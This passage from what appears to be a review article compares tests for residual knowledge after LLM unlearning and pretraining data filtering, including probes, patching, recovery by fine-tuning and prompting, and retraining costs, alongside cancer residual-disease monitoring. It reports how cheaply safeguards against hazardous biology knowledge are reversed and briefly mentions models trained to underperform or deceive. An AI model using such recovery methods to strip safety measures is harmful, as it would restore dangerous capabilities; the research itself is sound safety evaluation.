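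Another approach replaces the trained probe with the original model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, run the original model on a question, swap in the unlearned model's hidden state at one layer, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They do the same with the hidden state of a model retrained without the forget set. The score for that layer is

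erasure = fall with the unlearned model's state ÷ fall with the retrained model's state

capped between 0 and 1. They then average the layers, giving more weight to those where the retrained model's state causes a larger fall.

Models trained without 10% of the forget set scored between 0.10 and 0.15 on the patching test, and those trained without half of it scored between 0.46 and 0.50. This check is the closest thing in unlearning research to diluting leukemic marrow with normal marrow to find a test's detection limit. But even the models that had learned the least had learned half of the material, so the check does not establish how small a residue the test can find. In a comparison of 20 metrics, patching had the highest AUC, 0.971, for separating models that had learned the facts from models that had not. The test's inventors ran that comparison themselves, on a small model, and the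 test needs a reference model retrained without the forget set.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Retraining a model to test whether it can recover unlearned facts can teach it those facts. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened does not help a model work out when the World Health Organization was founded, so if accuracy on the untaught facts rises, they were most likely already in the weights.

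They define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. These facts included historical dates, academic subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

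The control used random birthdays for invented people. After training on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the rest, compared with 25% for guessing, so the retraining taught it very little about the birthdays it wasn't shown.

When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Correct guesses count toward this rate, so if the original model got almost every birthday right, a model that never knew any would have a recovery rate of about 32%. Those two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger conclude that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. That weakens the case for judging methods on TOFU, where the facts are always added by fine-tuning.

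The researchers also built a model that was certain to still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest of the unlearned ones back to 83%.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because if an unlearning method hid every fact in a different part of the network, bringing back some facts might not bring back others. The design also works only for knowledge that divides into independent facts, so it cannot test a skill such as programming. Much of a virologist's dangerous knowledge is probably closer to a skill than to a set of independent facts.

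### Do recovery tests bound what prompts can reach?

Developers who keep their weights private mainly worry about prompts, and nobody can try them all. A recovery test would be useful to them if it reliably recovered at least as much knowledge as any prompt could. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this by running 11 tests on each of 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five of the tests used prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity.

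| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, direct questions | After the best prompting test | After the best altering test | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

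Representation rerouting, which diverts a model's internal activity on dangerous text, would have looked successful if judged only by the prompting tests. But altering the model restored nearly all of its lost accuracy. Only TAR withstood the tests that altered the model, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

The better of two fine-tuning tests matched or beat the best of five prompting tests on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompting test, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of how much prompting can recover, but not a strict upper bound. The sample is also less varied than 65 separate models would be, since 64 of them are successive versions from eight training runs, all based on one original model.

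The fine-tuning tests used biology papers, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from new learning. This would push the estimate up, which does little harm if the purpose is a cautious estimate but matters if a developer wants to know how much knowledge survived the unlearning.

Even a reliable upper bound would not show which of two models is safer against prompts. In *REBEL* (2026), the unlearning methods NPO and SimNPO had similar standard scores on the TOFU benchmark, but adaptive prompting succeeded 36% of the time against one and 60% against the other. The paper concludes that neither standard scores nor the speed of relearning reliably ranks methods by how much prompts can recover.

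The 11 tests also overlapped a great deal. Che and colleagues found that three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the tests worked across models, so three numbers per model could in principle capture most of what the tests measured. The two fine-tuning tests that used biology text gave results unlike the rest, while fine-tuning on unrelated text gave results similar to those of some prompting tests.

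### Models known to be hiding facts

In most of these experiments, nobody knows what the unlearned models still contain, so when tests disagree, nobody can tell which one is wrong. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built small models whose contents are known. Kaleem taught them the birth cities of invented people, then made two kinds of model that did not give the cities for 48 of those people. Kaleem retrained one kind from the start without those 48, so it never learned their cities. The other kind learned them and then went through unlearning that changed only the upper layers, so the facts were still in the lower layers.

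Direct questions could not distinguish treated models from models that never learned the facts. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55 on both models used, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, and rewording the questions raised it to 0.58 at most. A developer who relied on questions would have passed models that certainly contained the facts. Other tests did distinguish them. The AUCs below are for Qwen3 and compare each treated model with the one that never learned the facts. An AUC below 0.5 means the treated model tended to score lower on that test.

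| Test | Facts known to be hidden | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Model's own output layer applied to middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Recovery test on people left out of the training | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

RMU passes the linear probe and clearly fails the recovery test, although both tests had detected the hidden facts in models known to contain them. Kaleem draws the same conclusion about NPO. The evidence for NPO is weaker, because with 48 people in each comparison a single score of 0.58 to 0.61 is hard to distinguish from 0.5. However, all the NPO runs scored above 0.5, including two on GPT-2 that scored 0.61 and 0.69. NPO also had to damage Qwen3's general predictions more than the experiment's original rules allowed.

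The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where every unlearned model gave the right city a much lower probability than a model never trained on the person did. After RMU, the average log-probability was 8 units lower, making the city about 3,000 times less likely. Lack of knowledge about a person would not be expected to lower the probability of the correct city in particular. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right answer for people that no model had been trained on. But the drop was larger for the people whose information was unlearned.

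This test needs only output probabilities and a reference model, and it flagged every unlearned model. But all of those models had been unlearned with some form of suppression. A method that really removed the facts might also push their probability too low, so a positive result, like flat loss around unlearned text, is best read as a sign that a model has undergone unlearning.

### When a trace counts as knowledge

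Researchers disagree about whether a readable trace means that unlearning has failed. Under the strict definition, it does, because a model retrained without the forget set would have no such trace. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) takes this view and argues that output tests, though useful for measuring what leaks to users, cannot be the only sign of success when the goal is to remove the data's influence.

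Other results show that a trace of information inside a model does not necessarily mean the model will reveal it to a user. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes eight small models, each of which had memorized one secret. Unlearning stopped four of them from producing it and failed on the other four, yet a probe scored a perfect 1.000 on all eight, so its score could not distinguish the two groups. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the more general point that finding information in a hidden state does not show how the model turns information into action.

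Some probes do respond to unlearning. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model's internal activity distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones. The signal survived when the model was prompted to deceive and when it was trained to underperform. After unlearning, it fell to the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer, most completely with RMU. In three separate studies, however, further training brought back knowledge that RMU had apparently removed, so this test alone can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

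*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found cases in which a test of the model's parameters and a test of its behavior disagreed. The data could not show whether the behavioral test was missing something or the parameter test was detecting changes that don't affect behavior.

Much of the dispute goes away once a claim of removal specifies who would be using the model. Someone who can only send messages to a model cannot read its hidden states, so a trace of the knowledge there matters only if some prompt can bring it out. Someone with the weights can train a probe or retrain the model, so for that person recovery tests are more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues' patching test comes closer to measuring usable knowledge than an ordinary probe does, because it checks whether the original model can turn the unlearned model's hidden state into an answer. But anyone who had the original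 model would not need the unlearned one.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be as safe as removing it. They still prefer to test for removal, because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist prompts.

### Which tests to pair

The best-supported pair of tests is a linear probe and a recovery test on held-out facts. The probe measures the model's activations, while the recovery test measures what the model can produce after its weights are changed, and the two have given conflicting results on the same RMU model. The recovery test detects knowledge that is no longer linearly readable. It can fail because of an unlucky training run or because the unlearning method obstructs further training, as repeated tests of TAR showed. A probe avoids both problems because it leaves the model unchanged.

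Harder prompts and safe questions on neighboring topics should also be used together. Harder prompts reveal when a model still has the knowledge but fails to give it in response to familiar wordings, as with SimNPO. If a model withstands these prompts, the safe questions show whether that is because it has lost the whole subject, as with RMU on Llama-3-8B.

Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as prompting on 60 to 64 of 65 models, so prompting adds less to a recovery test when estimating the worst case. Prompting is still needed for claims about users who don't have the weights. Checking the model's most probable answer letter as well as the one it writes seems to add very little, as does running several similar prompting tests.

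None of these studies reports how often a second test catches residual knowledge that the first missed, which a developer would need to know to calculate the benefit of using both tests. Kaleem's models come closest to providing this figure because their contents are known. But only five of them have hidden facts, and the probe and the recovery test both detected the facts in all five, so there are no misses to count.

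## Experiments on training data: what it costs to restore knowledge

A developer who filters the training data has a stronger case that the model lacks dangerous knowledge than one who uses unlearning. Unlearning starts with a model that has the knowledge, so tests have to show that it is gone. A model trained on filtered data has only the dangerous knowledge it learned from documents the filter missed or could work out from related subjects.

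A yes-or-no recovery test is of little use for a filtered model, because anyone with its weights can train it on the missing subject until the knowledge appears. With enough training, even a model that started with no knowledge of the subject would test positive. Researchers therefore measure how much training it takes, in steps, tokens, computation or dollars. In the studies below, some filtered language models recovered after as few as 100,000 tokens, while others still had not recovered after 300 million. Much of that difference comes from what each study counted as recovery.

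### A third of the score above chance

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

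The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

A third of the above-chance score went and two thirds stayed. Allowing for the errors, the share removed was between about 28% and 39%.

That share also depends on the assumption that a model with no weapons knowledge would score 25%. Such a model may score higher, because some WMDP questions give away their answers. If it would score 29%, the filter removed about 62% of what there was to remove. Chen and colleagues did not measure how such a model scores.

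Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and scored all but one of the classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. But when they added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

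The experiment did not measure how much of the reduction further training or information in the prompt could reverse, which was left to future work. It therefore supports a claim of partial removal but gives no estimate of what it would take to undo that removal.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

*Deep Ignorance* measured resistance to further training. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, after documents about hazardous biology had been filtered out. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A less strict version sent some of those documents to a classifier, which could keep them.

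They then trained the models further on scientific text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the subjects throughout this training. In earlier work, researchers had consistently undone safeguards added after training in several hundred steps or fewer. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous text.

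The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so that number is a minimum for that kind of further training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead cite it as the maximum number of steps needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such training run costs about $50 in computing and conclude that anyone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Fifty dollars does pay for a run of that length, but *Deep Ignorance* presents its models as still resistant at the end.

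Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone able to run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and argues that good training text is likely to be harder to get. Its experiments used WMDP's ready-made collection of documents, and it suggests that a comparable one could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truly dangerous material might cost more, since fewer people have the expertise to assemble it. But the paper acknowledges that how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the results of training on it is not well understood.

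One of their failed experiments also shows why a rising score is hard to interpret. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with false information, expecting that a model trained on the result would learn the truth more slowly. Instead, this training often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology questions. False information should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at guessing. Training on accurate documents may have the same effect.

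### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can also use information that is not in its weights. If a user pastes a paragraph into the prompt, or a search tool retrieves it, the model can answer questions about that paragraph without having trained on it.

*Deep Ignorance* tested this by having a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as expected, since the filter was designed to leave general reading ability intact. Restoring a fact can therefore take as little as finding a page that states it.

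Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer. No combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with relevant information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their knowledge localization method to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on who supplies the information. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a person with a suitable search tool could read the results themselves, so the model would add little. That is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so when a model can combine many papers that the person would struggle to understand. A developer who keeps the weights private could also make use of the same weakness, by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. In either case, a claim that knowledge is absent from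 the weights does not cover a product that can search for it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole article, even one about hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

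At the largest size, the placeholder version did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Those ratios measure how little medicine the models knew before retraining. To measure recovery, the researchers trained the models on medical papers until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with the unlearning method RMU, and the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

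Token filtering therefore took about nine times as much further training to undo as document filtering, although the gap in starting knowledge had been more than 200-fold. The unlearned model's starting score was even more misleading. Before the further training, its loss on medical text was much higher than that of the filtered models, so an evaluator who tested only then would have ranked it as having the least medical knowledge, yet it was the first to recover.

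These results depend on how accurate the labels are. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the models then lost more general knowledge too.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Knowledge localization should be less affected by labeling errors. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabeled examples leaks into the parts of the network that the developer keeps. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left some Spanish stories unlabeled.

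They also trained ordinary models on English plus known amounts of Spanish to measure the loss each amount produced. After training on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, a localized model performed on Spanish like an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so less than 1% of the exposure had leaked. In the experiment's largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled.

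A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After biology was removed from it, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology articles to match the loss of an unfiltered model. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 92 million. An unlearned model needed 13 million.

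The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered and localized models needed roughly two thirds of that amount to recover, which looks like learning the subject from scratch. The unlearned model needed about a tenth, so it had probably kept much of what it appeared to have lost. The localized model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its recovery. To check this, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance. In the later stages of retraining, the localized model recovered much as one of these did.

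Roland and colleagues used a different kind of recovery test for GRAM, their method with removable modules. They gave every model the same sample of about 500,000 tokens and measured how much performance returned. They express performance as a compute ratio, the share of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the model does as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training.

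In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a GRAM module resisted this further training about as well as filtering did. The same training mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method. When half the training data had no labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, before any attempt at recovery. Filtering fails here because it treats unlabeled dangerous text as ordinary text.

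Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removed knowledge seemed harder to restore in larger models, with both GRAM and filtering. Part of that trend comes from the experiment's design, because the recovery sample stayed the same size while the training data grew with the model. At 50 million parameters, the sample was about 20% as large as the text on one dangerous subject in the full training data, and at 5 billion it was about 0.2% as large. Roland and colleagues say the sample represents a limited adversary, and they expect that much more data would bring partial recovery even after filtering. The compute ratios are also relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects, as Roland and colleagues note in their technical post.

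The GRAM results measure only next-token prediction, so they don't show what the models could do on a practical task. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would preserve the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

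### Eighty dollars for viral proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do to a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. As a precaution, the makers of two well-known biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left viral data out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, tested how long such a precaution lasts.

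Researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test had the models fill in hidden amino acids, and another compared their predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, mutation predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 means the predictions rank the mutations exactly as the measurements do. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers call filtering moderately effective.

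The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered the ability to fill in viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the original training. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of computing. These figures are ranges because they tested the model only at intervals.

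The recovered model could match the unfiltered model on one score without regaining the whole ability, so Maiwald and colleagues trained both further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral measurements kept out of that training, the two finished within 0.001 of each other and the still-filtered model finished 0.063 behind, which is good evidence that the recovery was real.

The price excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. The researchers consider this reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but they warn that the exclusion may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. They trained each model only once and used one family of models. The cost rose with model size, and they think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They measured how well the models predicted viral proteins but did not measure the ability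 to cause harm.

### Training against the removed text

A developer still has the documents that a filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used such documents to make the removed knowledge harder to recover. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. At regular intervals during training, they also updated each model to make it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

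They then trained the finished models on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. At the largest size, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, just over 20 times the filtered model's 0.10 million. At the smallest size, 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the number of tokens needed at the largest size to only 0.15 million. DETER barely changed performance on general text but made the model worse at biology.

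Medical documents helped shape a DETER model's weights, so it does not belong in the same category as models that never saw the material. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether it contains less medical knowledge than a filtered model or is simply harder to teach. On medical exam questions, its advantage over a token-filtered model disappeared by the end of further training. Every method they tested also reached the target within the budget. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's original training, so they call these budgets small.

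The figure for filtering, a hundred thousand tokens, is about the length of a novel. A model is unlikely to learn medicine from so little text, which raises doubts about what the test measured. The target was the loss on research papers of an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could close much of the gap by learning how research papers are written. Roland and colleagues reduced this problem in the GRAM experiments by including ordinary scientific papers in the general training data.

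### What the cost depends on

| Study | Largest model | Target or budget | After filtering | After other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Budget of about 300 million tokens | Still resisting at the end | Circuit breaking gave way much sooner |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Match an unfiltered model on medical papers | Documents: 1.5 times the cost after unlearning; tokens: 13 times | Unlearning: the reference for these ratios |
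| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Match an unfiltered model on biology articles | 85–92 million tokens | Localization: 92 million; unlearning: 13 million |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Budget of about 500,000 tokens | Strong resistance | GRAM: similar to filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Match an unfiltered model on viral sequences | $47–79 | Not tested |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Match an unfiltered model on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | DETER: 2.09 million; unlearning after filtering: 0.15 million |

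The costs in the table depend heavily on the stopping rule. In the protein study, the same 3-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered one on mutation predictions after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23 at the same rate. It took much more training to match it at filling in sequences, and a developer could truthfully report the price of reaching either point. Matching an unfiltered model also doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, so someone could restore everything the filter had removed and still have a weak model. With a stronger model, restoring only a small part of the missing knowledge might be enough to make it dangerous.

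The number of training tokens needed to restore knowledge doesn't show how hard the data is to obtain. Published protein sequences cost almost nothing, while instructions that an expert has never written down may be impossible to buy. A token count also doesn't distinguish carefully chosen text from padding, although an attacker with better text would presumably need fewer tokens.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models recovered after a smaller share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. These results conflict partly because larger medical models were trained on more text, whereas all the protein models were trained on the same amount. But the number of tokens needed also followed different trends. In the *DETER* experiments, document-filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens at the largest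 size than at the smallest, while larger protein models needed more. None of the models tested comes near the size of a leading commercial model, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from either trend.

If researchers restore the knowledge for $80, the cheapest method costs at most $80, but if they fail after 10,000 steps, they have shown only that their own method needs more steps, and a better one may need fewer. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that other methods would likely recover more knowledge from its models. Better methods could therefore lower a published recovery cost.

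The amount of training needed to restore knowledge depends on the model and the kind of training used, whereas a detection limit is a property of the test. A model with residual knowledge still needs some training, and a model with none can learn the subject with a finite amount. Filtered models can serve as the blank, since they need roughly as much training as it takes to learn the subject for the first time. The unlearned Wikipedia model needed about a seventh as much, which is strong evidence that it still had residual knowledge.

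Knowledge that is hard to restore hasn't necessarily been removed. The DETER model took 20 times as much training to restore as a filtered model, even though it had more exposure to the medical text. Something other than missing knowledge must have slowed its learning, and the same obstacle could hide residual knowledge from a recovery test.

To set a detection limit for a recovery test, researchers would have to train models on known small amounts of a subject and find the smallest amount that noticeably reduces the retraining needed to restore knowledge of it. Shilov and colleagues already have a suitable set of models, trained on English with measured amounts of Spanish, but they used these models to calibrate the loss before retraining, not the amount of retraining needed for recovery.

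## Repeated observation: following patients and released models

A test shows the state of a patient's marrow on the day a doctor takes the sample. Leukemia cells that the test missed can multiply later, so doctors repeat it for years. A released model's weights don't change in this way, so it is less obvious what a developer would gain by testing it again. Even in medicine, repeated testing doesn't always help. In the one large randomized comparison for acute myeloid leukemia, monitored patients as a whole lived no longer than those who weren't monitored.

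### When doctors test again

About a third of younger adults with acute myeloid leukemia have an NPM1 mutation. *Two Decades of NPM1-Mutated Acute Myeloid Leukemia* reports that, under the 2025 consensus by Cloos and colleagues, these patients have a blood test after two rounds of chemotherapy and a marrow test when treatment ends. For the period after treatment, *Acute Myeloid Leukemia Stem Cells in Minimal/Measurable Residual Disease Detection* (2023) gives the advice that preceded this consensus, which was to test marrow every three months for two years, or blood every four to six weeks.

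The consensus also lowered the cutoff for a positive marrow result at the end of treatment from 2% to 0.1%. These percentages give the amount of mutated NPM1 relative to the amount of a normal gene, ABL1. Results between 0.001% and 0.1% count as "low-level", and how well they predict relapse is still uncertain. Cloos and colleagues also sort patients' responses into three categories (optimal, warning and high risk of treatment failure), so that doctors can interpret a level in light of the patient's genetics.

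A single reading above the cutoff is not enough to establish a relapse. *Molecular monitoring versus standard clinical care in younger adults* (Potter, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2025) reports on the UK trials AML17 and AML19, in which doctors took samples after each round of chemotherapy and then every three months for three years. The trials defined molecular relapse as a change from a negative to a positive result and molecular progression as a more than tenfold rise in the level, and both had to be confirmed by a second consecutive sample. Current guidelines count both as a relapse.

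Confirming positive results matters because three years of quarterly testing gives 12 chances for a false alarm. If each test gives a false positive in 5% of patients without leukemia, and the errors are independent, 46% of those patients would have at least one false alarm over the three years. Requiring a second positive sample would cut this to about 3%. It would not help much when a harmless clone causes the positive result, because the clone would probably appear in both samples.

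According to Potter and colleagues, every patient whose level keeps rising goes on to an overt relapse within weeks to months. How much warning a test gives depends on how fast the leukemia grows. The leukemia has to double a little more than 12 times to grow from one cell in 100,000 to 5% of the marrow, roughly the level at which a relapse is visible under a microscope. If it doubles every ten days, that takes about four months, so a quarterly test should detect it before then. If it doubles every five days, that takes two months, so all of this growth can happen between two tests.

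### Staying negative

Mantle cell lymphoma, an aggressive cancer of white blood cells, usually responds to treatment at first and then returns. *Dissecting minimal residual disease dynamics to improve outcome prediction* (Cordero, Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used all of each patient's results instead of those from a single date. The data came from a trial of 300 patients in Italy and Portugal, of whom 117 had at least three marrow results after treatment began and 95 had at least four blood results. A program grouped the patients by how their results changed over time, without using information about who had relapsed.

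The researchers merged the program's groups into two. In the favorable one, the disease mostly became undetectable and stayed that way. In the unfavorable one, it persisted, fluctuated or came back. Based on marrow results, 30 of the 85 patients with a favorable course relapsed, compared with 27 of the 32 with an unfavorable course. The rate of disease progression in the unfavorable group was 4.2 times that in the favorable group based on marrow results, and 5.7 times based on blood results.

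They then applied the same groups to a second European trial. Blood results from 182 patients separated the groups even more clearly, with a ratio of 8.5, while marrow results from 70 patients gave a ratio of only 2.3. Among patients whose blood results placed them in the best group, 37% still relapsed.

Part of the advantage of repeated tests comes from how the results are collected. A patient must stay in follow-up for some time to have four results, and a test that turns positive in the third year may be detecting the start of the relapse it is supposed to predict. Cordero and colleagues therefore also classified patients using only the results up to a fixed date, and counted only later relapses. The groups still differed significantly at every date they tried, from 6 to 30 months. This is the better evidence that a series of results predicts more than a single one. However, the patients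 had older treatments, and the classification was less certain for those with fewer than six results.

Tests for colorectal cancer show a similar gain. After surgery, any remaining tumor releases fragments of DNA into the blood. *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer* (Koo, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that one blood test identifies about 60% of the patients who later relapse, while a series of tests identifies 85% to 95%. Repeating the test helps because each test is another chance to find the cancer and because the cancer grows between tests.

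### Does monitoring help patients?

Retrospective studies that compare patients treated at molecular relapse with patients treated at overt relapse are easy to misread when they measure survival from the relapse. Suppose two patients both die in December. A sensitive test found one patient's relapse in June, and a microscope found the other's in September. Measured from the relapse, the first patient survived twice as long, although earlier detection did not extend that patient's life. Before there was a randomized trial, many hematologists thought treatment was clearly more effective at molecular relapse. Leotta, Condorelli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Prevention and Treatment of Acute Myeloid Leukemia Relapse* that several studies had clearly shown this.

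Random assignment avoids this problem. Potter and colleagues assigned 425 patients to monitoring and 212 to ordinary care without it, and measured survival from the day of assignment. Doctors received the monitoring results and decided for themselves whether to change treatment. After three years, 70% of the monitored patients were alive, compared with 73% of the others. The ratio of death rates was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.49, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

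Monitored patients had a third fewer overt relapses. The difference disappeared when the researchers also counted molecular relapses. Doctors had evidently treated some relapses before they became overt, but this did not make patients live longer across the whole group.

One reason is that the warning often came too late. Of the monitored patients, 166 had a relapse of either kind:

- In 75, doctors started treatment while the relapse was still only molecular.
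- In 55, monitoring detected the relapse, but the leukemia was already visible under a microscope in the same sample or in the one taken to confirm it.
- In 25, monitoring missed the relapse, in 11 cases because the patient or doctor had stopped the tests.
- In 11, there was time to act, but the leukemia became visible before treatment began.

Requiring a confirming sample prevents false alarms but delays warnings. Thirty of the 55 late warnings came from patients whose leukemia had become visible by the time of that sample.

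Monitoring did benefit patients whose leukemia had both an NPM1 mutation and a mutation called FLT3-ITD. Of these 140 patients, 69% of those monitored were alive at three years, compared with 58% of the rest. The monitored patients died at about half the rate of the others (ratio 0.53, interval 0.31 to 0.91). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and both trials pointed the same way, but it rests on 54 deaths. Potter and colleagues suggest that this type of leukemia responds poorly to chemotherapy once it has fully returned, so starting treatment early matters more. *Single-Cell Multi-Omics Identifies Measurable Residual Disease Targets* offers much the same explanation and adds that lower-risk patients can often reach a second remission even after a full relapse.

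The trial tested monitoring together with how doctors chose to respond, which was mostly with more chemotherapy. Better drugs might make an early warning more valuable. Results in the trials of tumor DNA in blood also depended on the treatment that followed a positive test. Koo and colleagues review three of these trials in colorectal cancer, and *ctDNA-Guided Adjuvant Atezolizumab in Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer* (2025) reports a fourth, IMvigor011.

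| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMIC | 455 with stage II colon cancer | Chemotherapy guided by the blood test, or usual care | 15.3% had chemotherapy, against 27.9%; 88% and 87% alive without relapse at five years |
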